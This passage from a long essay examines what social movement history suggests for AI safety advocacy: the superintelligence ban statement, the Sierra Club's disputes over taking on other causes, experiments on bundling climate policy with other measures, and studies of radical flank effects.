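Meyer argues more generally that changes in politics explain more about when a movement grows than differences in tactics and claims do. People listen when experts and officials openly disagree and the losing side turns to the public for help. On this view, the Freeze movement's single demand gave people who were already alarmed something to support, but it did not create the movement. A well-written demand in 1975 would probably have failed.

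### The superintelligence statement

The closest thing to the Freeze in AI is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter, the ban has no fixed end date, and it would not apply to existing AI products.

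The signatories had little else in common. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. As with the antiballistic missiles, they didn't have to agree on their reasons. The statement's short introduction mentions several, including the loss of jobs and civil liberties, risks to national security, and extinction.

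A simple reading of the reactor study therefore doesn't fit it well. It has one demand, but someone coding it the way Piazza and Wang's protests were coded might record four claims. Given their result on environmental claims, it makes sense to ask whether the extra reasons support the main demand. Lost jobs and loss of control are both reasons not to build superintelligence, so mentioning them should do little harm. A paragraph on copyright or facial recognition would be more likely to dilute the message, because it concerns systems that the prohibition would leave in use.

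That is also the statement's weakness as a basis for an alliance. A prohibition on superintelligence would do nothing for someone arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. People who prioritize present harms can object, as the older peace groups did to the Freeze, that the single issue does not address the underlying problem. They can still sign the statement, but they have little reason to give it much time.

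So far the statement has been more successful at gathering signatures than at changing policy. No major government has adopted the prohibition, and AI companies are still developing more capable systems. The walkout of October 2026 demanded a freeze, and the London march a month later demanded a pause. These demands were similarly simple, but that doesn't show that the statement prompted them, since people had been marching for a pause since 2023. Meyer's work on the Freeze suggests looking for smaller effects, such as officials beginning to describe superintelligence as something a government could forbid, or talks that take up part of the idea. Even then, it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of new AI systems, which alarm people on their own.

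If a government responds, the demand to ban superintelligence will be easier to weaken than a demand to stop a reactor. People can tell whether a reactor is running, and seismographs can detect most nuclear tests. There is no agreed way to tell when a system has become superintelligent, or when a company has started to develop one. A legislature could ban "superintelligence" but define it so that no current project qualified, much as the test ban let testing continue underground. A limit on the computing power used to train a system would be easier to check, but difficult to explain to a crowd, and it might need frequent revision. A coalition could use the simple demand in public and agree privately, before any vote, on the weakest law it would accept. It would also help to know which members intend to stay for a second campaign if that law passes.

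Campaigns against particular data centres match the reactor study better. They have a local target, a company that can cancel the project, and a clear result. Neighbours may oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills, all of which are reasons to stop the same project. A safety group that joined them and added the risk of human extinction would be testing the least certain part of Piazza and Wang's findings, and could harm the neighbours' campaign. It could provide volunteers and legal help without adding its own demand.

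## What happened when environmental groups took on more causes

A safety group that helps neighbours fight a data centre can stop helping when the campaign ends, but an organization that adopts a new cause usually keeps it for years, which gradually changes who joins, donates and votes in its elections. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental organizations in the United States, has argued about whether to take on other causes since at least the 1960s. Its history gives some reasons for caution, but only weak support for the popular claim that taking on other causes ruined it.

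### How a wider agenda changes who joins

A wider agenda can make a group larger or smaller, depending on what supporters have to accept. Jeffrey Heninger explains in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that it can shrink a group because more people agree with environmentalists about the environment alone than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

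Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60 percent of adults want stricter pollution laws, 50 percent want a higher minimum wage, and 35 percent want both. A group that expects its members to support both can recruit from 35 percent of adults. A coalition that welcomes anyone who supports either can recruit from 75 percent, but it can't assume that people who joined for one demand will work for the other.

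When a group announces a position, some of the people who dislike it don't renew their membership, even though few groups make members sign a list of positions. The people who stay are more likely to approve of the next addition, and so are the new members the first one attracted. A group can therefore change its positions a lot without ever defying its members. The harm may only become apparent when the group needs a favour from a legislator who used to listen to the people who left.

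### Diablo Canyon and the immigration votes

For about sixty years after its founding in 1892, the Sierra Club worked almost entirely on public land. When it took up pesticides and toxic waste in the 1960s, some of its leaders objected. One board member, Alexander Hildebrand, thought the club was losing its focus. According to Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, he dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Few environmentalists today would call pesticides a side issue, so a group's current leaders may be poor judges of what belongs in its core mission.

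The dispute over Diablo Canyon concerned compromise as well as scope. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a nuclear plant at the Nipomo Dunes on the California coast. In 1966 the Sierra Club's board accepted a plant at Diablo Canyon, a less famous site nearby, so that the company would spare the dunes. David Brower, the executive director, didn't think the club should trade one wild place for another, and he kept fighting the decision. The members upheld the board's decision in 1967 by about two to one.

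Brower's opponents had other complaints. He spent heavily on books and newspaper advertisements, often without the board's approval, and the club had lost its tax-deductible status because of his advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon. In 1969 he led a slate of candidates for the board, lost, and resigned. He then founded Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power.

The split did the club no obvious harm. Its membership had grown from about 7,000 to more than 70,000 under Brower and kept growing after he left. By 1974 its board opposed new reactors too. The change came too late to stop the company from building its plant at Diablo Canyon.

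The later fights over immigration were more clearly about adjacent work. Some members argued that immigration harmed the environment by increasing the American population. Others thought a campaign against immigration would be unjust and would drive away allies the club needed. The board declared the club neutral in 1996. Opponents forced a vote in 1998, and about 60 percent of voters chose to stay neutral, though only around one in seven members took part.

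In 2004, three candidates who wanted less immigration ran for the Sierra Club's board, including Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Outside groups urged their supporters to join the club and vote. Membership was cheap and few members normally voted, so a fairly small number of newcomers might have taken over the club. Its leaders warned members about this, turnout rose, and all three candidates lost heavily.

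Money also mattered. David Gelbaum, an investor, told the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that he had warned the club's director in the mid-1990s that it would never get a dollar from him if it came out against immigration. Gelbaum later gave the club more than $100 million. That doesn't prove his money decided the policy, because the members themselves voted for neutrality. But if they had voted the other way, the club could have lost more money from his leaving than from thousands of members cancelling.

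The Sierra Club stayed neutral on immigration, as some members had wanted, until 2013, when its board endorsed a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants.

### Social justice and the club's recent crisis

The New York Times published a long investigation of the Sierra Club in November 2025. According to the extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, the club's count of members and supporters had fallen 60 percent from four million in 2019. The club had laid off staff three times since 2022 while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit, and it was giving less to political campaigns.

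The newspaper blamed the Sierra Club's own choices. During Donald Trump's first term, donations were plentiful, and the club's leaders took up racial justice and labour, gay and immigrant rights. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, accepts this account and quotes a June 2025 letter in which a group of managers told the leaders that the club was "in a downward spiral".

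The club disputes most of the figures. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, puts the number of members and supporters at 3.38 million, including active email lists. A 60 percent drop from four million would leave 1.6 million, so the two sides are counting different things. Blackford says the club has changed how it counts members and now focuses on active people. Some of the reported loss could therefore be names that the club stopped counting, though her total isn't comparable with the 2019 figure either.

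She says the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. Its record year was 2019, when a capital campaign brought in gifts meant to last several years. Accounting rules count all of such a gift in the year it arrives, which makes fundraising look unusually high that year and unusually low in the years after. This is a fair objection to a chart that starts in 2019. But prices rose by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024, so if the club raised more than about $70 million in 2017, the extra $20 million did not keep up with inflation. The accounting rules also can't explain the club's three rounds of layoffs.

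She also rejects the claim that 108 staff worked solely on equity, saying the club encouraged all its employees to consider how their work served different groups of Americans. She says it spent $1.5 million on the 2024 elections, whereas the newspaper had reported no political donations.

Even if every figure in the investigation were right, the order of events would not show whether the wider agenda caused the club's income to fall. The club took on new causes while it was growing, and the growth probably helped pay for the new work. Its income then fell, but a fall would be expected after a surge of donations, however the club had spent the money.

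Karpf, a social movement scholar who sits on the club's board, attributes more than half of the breakdown in trust within the club to the aftermath of the pandemic. Volunteers elected by the members share leadership with hundreds of paid staff. This arrangement depends on people knowing one another, but online meetings replaced most in-person ones. He thinks Trump's return also hurt, because a second defeat shocks supporters less than the first and because activists worried about immigration raids have less time for climate work.

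Karpf also thinks the newspaper confused the club's internal rules with its campaigns. The club introduced a new process for handling complaints in about 2021, and many people disliked how it worked. That could cause years of bad feeling without taking any lobbyists off climate policy. As a board member, Karpf has reason to defend the club, but his distinction is a good one, because an organization can damage itself through the way it treats staff and volunteers while its public agenda stays the same.

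The club's board also dismissed Ben Jealous, its first Black executive director, in August 2025 after allegations of sexual harassment and mismanagement. He contested the decision. Robert Bullard, a sociologist who helped found research on environmental justice, had called for a vote of no confidence in Jealous after a dispute involving the mostly Black community of Shiloh, Alabama, according to doc.surf's *Sierra Club*. So at least some of the anger at the club's leaders came from people who wanted more attention to racial justice.

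McDonnell (2026), in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*, reports that many environmental groups have had financial trouble, with fewer small donations, cuts in federal funding and the loss of some large donors. That suggests much of the Sierra Club's decline had outside causes. But McDonnell also thinks the club caused some of its own problems through quarrels over members' choice of words and over subjects such as the Middle East and police brutality. Blackford told him that membership was rising again and that she wouldn't narrow the agenda.

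A better test would compare groups that broadened their agendas after 2016 with similar groups that did not. If the narrow groups lost as many members and as much money, that would suggest the wider agenda caused little of the loss. The evidence from the club alone makes it plausible that the new causes worsened its internal conflicts, but it can't show that they caused most of its membership loss.

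### The environmental justice groups' criticism

The strongest argument for taking on more causes came from people who thought the large organizations defined environmentalism too narrowly. In 1987 the United Church of Christ reported that race was the best predictor of which American communities had commercial hazardous waste facilities. National environmental groups often showed little interest when residents fought these sites.

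In March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, a community group in New Mexico, sent a letter with about a hundred signatories to the ten largest national environmental organizations, including the Sierra Club. The signatories accused these organizations of promoting conservation at the expense of working people and people of colour, and of taking money from polluting companies. They also objected that people of colour held few of the organizations' jobs and board seats, and asked that people of colour make up 35 to 40 percent of the workforce.

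The letter asked environmentalists for work that was already part of their mission. A waste incinerator pollutes the air whoever lives beside it, so a group that ignores the incinerators in poor districts is doing its core mission badly. Blackford makes a version of this argument when she calls equity part of how the club pursues its mission, and she told McDonnell that most coal plants stand in poor communities and communities of color. The argument works well for coal plants but does much less to explain why an environmental group should take a position on the Middle East.

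The criticism had results. Activists held a national summit in 1991, and in 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address pollution that fell disproportionately on minorities and the poor. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The large organizations hired more people of colour, though more slowly than the signatories had demanded, and set up environmental justice programmes.

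### Joining climate policy to jobs and social policy

Supporters of the Green New Deal, which Democrats introduced in Congress in February 2019, applied the same idea to legislation. Their resolution combined clean energy with measures on jobs, wages and education. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *A plan for equitable climate policy in the United States* that opponents will always present climate policy as a cost to ordinary families, so a package that also raises living standards is harder to attack.

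Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested whether voters agreed. In the summer of 2019 they asked 2,476 Americans about packages drawn from 40 climate, economic and social policies, some containing only climate measures. According to the researchers, quoted in Common Dreams (2020), economic measures such as a jobs guarantee or retraining for fossil fuel workers raised support for a package by an average of 12 percentage points. Social measures such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage raised it by 11.

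The effects differed by party. Democrats liked the economic measures more than Republicans did, but adding them didn't reduce Republican support. Government-run health insurance and free college raised overall support but lowered it among Republicans. The packages were especially effective among people of colour, which fits the environmental justice groups' complaint that a narrow agenda had left these people out. Stokes and Mildenberger say in their essay that combined policies expand support "even among Republicans", but the account that Common Dreams quotes supports only the weaker claim that the economic measures did not reduce Republican support.

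A later experiment, reported in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), had less encouraging results. It surveyed 2,521 American adults in August and September 2021. A control group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity standard, on their own. Four other groups rated the same policies paired with something else. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The last two columns leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

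| Climate policies paired with | Change in overall support | Support among liberals | Support among conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

None of the additions raised support. The social justice measures, which included a commission on equity and a quota of contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities, lowered support among conservatives and didn't raise it among liberals, who already supported the climate policies. The fall of 0.05 is equal to about 15 people in every 100 moving one step down the four-step scale. The pause on regulation, which the researchers included to appeal to conservatives, lost more support among liberals and gained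 almost none among conservatives. Even "somewhat" conservative respondents liked the climate policies less with the pause attached.

One of the two studies found a large gain from economic measures and the other found none, but they tested different policies. Bergquist and colleagues included several that helped workers through the change to clean energy, while Marshall and colleagues mostly used general ones such as higher taxes on the rich and a monthly cash payment. Two years of argument over the Green New Deal had also passed between the surveys. A cautious reading is that measures closely tied to the main policy can help and unrelated ones probably won't, which is similar to what Piazza and Wang found for the claims at antinuclear protests.

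Both experiments measured support for a whole package. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage may support a package because it includes one, without caring any more about the climate than before. This is fine if the package passes intact, but if legislators drop the wage increase to save money, that person may stop supporting the rest.

Voters also learn who is behind a proposal. McConnell (2022), *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, surveyed 1,203 residents of the rural American West in early 2021 and found that the phrase "the Green New Deal" lowered support for the same set of policies by 9.1 percentage points. Telling people how climate change would affect their own region did not remove the effect. Fewer than 1 percent of those contacted responded, so the exact figure may not hold for all rural westerners, but the finding fits earlier polling that McConnell cites. In December 2018,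 when few people had heard of the Green New Deal, 81 percent of registered voters supported it, including 57 percent of conservative Republicans. By the following April, most voters had heard of it, and Republican support had fallen sharply.

In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for example, Democrats combined large subsidies for clean energy with cheaper prescription drugs, and passed the law without any Republican votes. It was the largest climate law in American history, and a bill on climate alone might well have failed. In 2025 a Republican Congress repealed many of the subsidies.

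### How the environment became a partisan issue

The environment was once a much less partisan issue in the United States. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, by Heninger at AI Impacts, describes how public concern grew during the 1980s while the gap between the parties narrowed. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention, which President George H. W. Bush supported, without a roll-call vote. In Heninger's view, Republicans turned against environmentalism only after 1990.

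Heninger thinks activists could have prevented much of this. They allied with Al Gore and other Democrats without also courting rising Republicans. They backed a 1993 energy tax that exempted favoured industries and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions that negotiators completed after the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty of that kind. Both measures were flawed, and opponents rallied against them. Later, environmental organizations adopted their allies' positions on other subjects, which he calls mission creep. He acknowledges that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame, but he focuses on activists because other movements can learn from their choices.

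The dates are a problem for this argument. *Party polarization on environmental issues* finds that party affiliation has mattered more and more to politicians' environmental scores since the late 1970s, more than a decade before the turning point Heninger describes. He relies more on opinion polls, and voters may have followed their politicians after a delay. If so, activists who chose Democratic allies around 1990 were partly responding to a division that already existed in Congress.

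Environmentalists also worked with some Republicans. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with the first Bush administration on the system for trading pollution permits that Congress adopted in 1990 to reduce acid rain. In 2008 Gore's organization paid for a television advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, sat beside the Democratic Speaker Nancy Pelosi and called for action on climate change. Such alliances last only as long as the politician's party tolerates them, and Gingrich disowned the advertisement when he ran for president.

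Industry had strong reasons to make climate change a party issue. Limits on emissions threatened the core business of coal and oil companies, and in the 1990s they and conservative think tanks attacked the science and argued that acting on it would cost too much. Environmental groups would have faced the same opposition even if they had been polite and taken no position on issues like abortion. The parties were also dividing on many other subjects at the time, as conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans lost their seats or switched parties.

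Heninger's best reply is that none of this had to happen, because conservative parties in other rich countries kept supporting environmental policy. His main example, Britain, became less persuasive in October 2025, when the Conservative leader promised to repeal the country's main climate law.

Mission creep explains the early division least well, because the Sierra Club stayed neutral on immigration until 2013, when the parties were already far apart on climate. Taking on more causes could still have made the gap harder to close, since a Republican who wanted to work with the club after that had more of its positions to explain to his voters. The choices of industry and party leaders probably account for most of the split, and activists' choices for a smaller part, though one activists could control. Despite these objections, the practical lesson AI Impacts draws still holds, which is that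 a movement should keep allies in both parties for as long as both are willing to work with it.

### Allies for AI safety

People who worry about catastrophic risk now have many potential allies. Unions fear for their members' jobs, parents worry about chatbots, artists object to companies training models on their work, and residents oppose data centres. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for allying with all of them. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. In a 2025 poll, women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety. In the same poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

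Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. He thinks large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these as symptoms of a problem that also worries safety advocates, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. His argument resembles Judi Bari's about loggers and forests, and it has the same weakness. A company could treat its workers well, protect children and pay for its own electricity while building a system that nobody can control.

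Leicht predicts in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a broad movement would drift. The most useful policies change as the technology does, and a campaign organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could tell from the number of deaths whether they were making progress. AI safety has no such measure, so leaders would find it hard to persuade a large membership to change course.

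He also expects other causes to capture the movement. Hostility to big companies, or concern about bias and the environment, would help recruit members, but these more popular ideas could take over once leaders struggled to say what the movement should ask for next. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do little to prevent catastrophe.

The Sierra Club's history offers some evidence on the fears of capture and drift. The immigration campaign of 2004 was an attempt at capture, and it failed because members noticed in time. The expansion into social justice was closer to drift, but the club's own leaders chose it. Most AI safety organizations don't let members elect the board, so an outside group couldn't take them over by signing up voters. A change of mission would more likely come from a large funder or new staff.

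Leicht accepts allies but wants them in separate groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. So he and McCoy could both welcome a parents' group that lobbies for safer chatbots, but they disagree about whether those parents should belong to a broad movement with AI safety in its name.

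So far, alliances built around a single decision have the better record. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people in the entertainment industry supported a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, although it did not address copyright. The governor vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a narrower law, co-sponsored by Encode, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

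In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety advocates, artists, state officials and safety groups had all opposed the ban. Leicht credits public opposition that senators believed was genuine, and thinks it would have influenced them less if they had seen an organized campaign behind it. It helped that the allies only had to block the ban. They all wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI, and didn't have to agree on how states should use it.

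Blackford says the Sierra Club also drew attention to data centres and rising energy prices in the November 2025 elections, and that this helped win races for governor, mayor and utility commissions. High electricity bills would have angered voters anyway, so it is uncertain how much the club contributed. The results also concern where companies build and who pays for the power, and a company that can't build in one state can often build in another.

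The broadest coalitions are the least tested. The Pro-Human AI Coalition and the October walkout are evidence that very different groups will appear together in public, but as of late 2026 it is too early to credit the walkout with a law or a change in any company's policy.

If these coalitions grow, they could become associated with one party as quickly as the Green New Deal did. Several of the walkout's best-known partners, such as the Sunrise Movement and Women's March, belong to the American left, whereas the superintelligence statement had prominent signatories from both left and right. A coalition could test for this problem cheaply by repeating McConnell's experiment, describing the same AI policy to Republicans and Democrats with and without the coalition's name. If naming the coalition greatly reduced support in one party, that would be a reason to let another group present the bill.

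The climate experiments suggest that adding child safety or jobs to a bill on dangerous AI would not by itself make it much more popular with voters. The benefit would come from the support of organizations that can fill a hearing room and call legislators. Those organizations will expect help with their own bills in return, so a safety group with two lobbyists should decide beforehand how much of the lobbyists' time it can spare.

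## Moderate and radical groups in the same movement

A safety group can decide how its two lobbyists spend their time, but not what other people do for the same cause. While the lobbyists talk to a legislator's staff, other activists may be occupying an AI company's lobby. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its radical groups. Several studies found that radicals make moderates slightly more popular, though the largest experiment found no such gain. The radicals themselves usually lose support.

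### How radicals can help or hurt moderates

Radicals can help moderate groups by making them look reasonable in comparison. Someone who has just watched activists block a road may find a group that organizes petitions more sensible than before. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for David Brower, the Sierra Club's uncompromising director, because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable." Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman quote Train in The Conversation article *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*.

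Radicals can also bring attention to a neglected subject. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups gained ground and policy changed.

Radical groups can harm moderate ones by association. A person who hears about tree spiking may think worse of every environmental group, including those that only publish reports. Whether contrast or association has the stronger effect depends partly on whether people see one movement or several distinct groups, and partly on the audience. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicals and moderates by how legitimate outside audiences consider their aims, language and tactics, so a legislator may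 consider a group radical when a student considers it moderate.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who named the effect in 1984, looked for it in the income of seven major American civil rights organizations. He was testing the common belief that Black militancy in the 1960s had turned white Americans against the whole movement. If it had, moderate groups should have received less of what Haines called "exogenous income", which Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains as money from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. According to Social Change Lab, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP. Groups that embraced Black Power, such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost much of their outside support.

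This is good evidence against a general backlash among donors, but weaker evidence that the militants caused the increase. Television coverage of police attacking peaceful marchers could have persuaded people to give, as could the major civil rights laws Congress had passed. Riots also made foundations and companies more eager to fund peaceful work in the cities, which is closer to Haines's explanation. Donations also don't measure what a movement achieves, since a group can raise more money while becoming more cautious to please its donors.

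Researchers also draw the line between radicals and moderates in different places. Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's organization among the radicals because it was more confrontational than the NAACP. Schifeling and Hoffman treat King as the moderate and Malcolm X as the radical who made him look reasonable. Both descriptions can be right for different audiences, but a researcher who can redraw the line after the fact will find the effect more easily.

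### Experiments that separate tactics from aims

Radical groups often have both extreme aims and extreme tactics, so it is hard to tell from history which of the two affects moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated aims from tactics in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

In the first experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals and using animal products. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group that held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

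The second experiment used the same design for climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its radical version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

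| What the other group was like | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When another group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose in both experiments, but radical aims had no reliable effect. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people treat tactics as better evidence of what a group is like, because a group can word its aims to make a good impression. Participants who read about radical tactics also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

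The gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. If you picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had not, the first would rate the moderate group higher only about 54 times in 100.

The radical group lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain. Radical aims cut the group's support from 4.46 to 2.53. A group that politely makes an extreme demand may therefore lose the most support while helping its allies the least. Neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the broader cause.

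Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may have favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. With a longer gap, they might remember only that climate activists throw stones. The experiments also didn't include an opponent who told participants that the two groups were the same.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

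*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tests for the effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so the polling company YouGov could survey 1,741 people three days before the protests began. It surveyed 1,415 of them again within about ten days of the protests ending.

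In Social Change Lab's earlier report of the survey, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Each extra point of increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with an extra increase of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it.

Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which at those rates would account for roughly a third of the small rises in identification and support. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest. The summit could also explain some of the link between awareness and both measures, since people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the protests and the climate.

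The researchers have a reasonable answer to that objection. If general interest in the climate were responsible, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies. They did not, as the estimate was slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is awkward for activists, because Friends of the Earth gained supporters without a matching gain in support for the policies it wants.

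The survey also found weak signs of polarization. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policies, while others tended to become less supportive. Brent Simpson worked on both this survey and the experiments with invented groups, so the two studies are not fully independent, but their methods differ enough that their agreement is still some evidence.

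### Divestment and the terms of the debate

Radical aims may affect what people discuss more than which group they like. In 2012 the climate activist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", and his organization, 350.org, urged universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Most earlier campaigners had asked for limits on emissions without singling out one industry.

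Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) analysed 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015, using software to map how issues were connected in the coverage and which were central to the debate. According to *The McKibben effect* (Roberts 2017), they found that the divestment campaign was on the edge of this network until the second half of 2012. It then moved to the centre, as did established liberal proposals such as a carbon tax. Both slipped back for a few quarters in 2014 and 2015 but stayed more central than at the start. The position that nothing needed doing lost ground.

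The campaign largely failed by its own financial measures, as it had little effect on the share prices of the big fossil fuel companies. But business newspapers took up a related idea, "stranded assets", meaning reserves of coal, oil and gas that companies might never be able to sell. The governor of the Bank of England was soon discussing it too. Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism itself, had much less influence on the coverage. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that investors could translate McKibben's argument into their own terms, while banks had little use for a call to abolish capitalism.

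Other explanations also fit the timing. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, and President Obama announced a climate plan the following June, so carbon policy would probably have become more prominent anyway. The financial argument was also older than the campaign. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies energy and financial markets, had published a report on unburnable carbon in 2011, and McKibben used its figures. He may have popularized a moderate idea rather than introduced a radical one that others later made more moderate.

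Schifeling and Hoffman's study still qualifies the experiments' findings about groups' aims. Simpson and colleagues asked whether people liked a moderate group, while this study examined which ideas newspapers discussed. An unpopular demand could get a milder proposal onto the agenda without changing opinions of any group.

### Moderates who keep their distance

Moderates have some control over whether people associate them with radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, adapted the climate groups that Simpson and colleagues had invented. The moderate group either endorsed the other group's actions or distanced itself from them. A radical flank made the moderates more popular only when they distanced themselves. On one question, their support was 4.60 when they distanced themselves from radicals and 3.72 when they distanced themselves from another moderate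 group. Their support was 3.96 when they endorsed radicals and 3.84 when they endorsed another moderate group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The American experiments tested only moderates who said nothing, a case the Austrian experiment did not include. Together, the experiments suggest that moderates gain most by openly disagreeing with radical tactics, a little by staying silent, and nothing by endorsing the tactics, though endorsement did not make the moderates less popular.

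A group can also win support from officials by distancing itself from another group. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s in *Are You One of Those Women?*. Political leaders were largely unreceptive to the campaigners at first. One women's group distanced itself from another to win the leaders' backing, and McCammon and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the groups contributed to a radical flank effect that helped the amendment succeed. Texas voters approved it in 1972. Congress approved a national amendment the same year, so support was growing well beyond Texas, and the conflict was probably only part of the reason the Texas amendment passed.

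This complicates the usual advice against infighting. A public disagreement over tactics can help a movement's most acceptable group. But the group it disowns may feel betrayed, and may have attracted much of the movement's attention. Moderates can limit the damage by criticizing a particular action rather than the people or the cause. Saying "We don't support blocking ambulances" makes later cooperation easier than calling another group extremists.

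### When the effect disappears or turns negative

The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, also had the least encouraging results. It tested how 8,001 French adults reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who learned of the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects grew as the actions became more extreme, and a moderate climate group gained no support.

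Smaller studies also found that activists make themselves unpopular, but found no damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics alienated people from the activists without reducing support for climate action. In a survey experiment by Joly, people disliked blockades, but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly. A sample of a few hundred can easily miss a small loss that a sample of 8,000 would detect, so the French result deserves more weight on this point. However, all these experiments measured first reactions, and people may get used to a protest or forget it.

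Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, tracked reactions over a longer period. They used a language model, checked against human judges, to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. The moderate group was Fridays for Future, which held authorized marches, and the radical group was Last Generation, which blocked roads. To separate the radicals' influence from general trends, they compared what followed coverage of Last Generation with what followed coverage of Fridays for Future.

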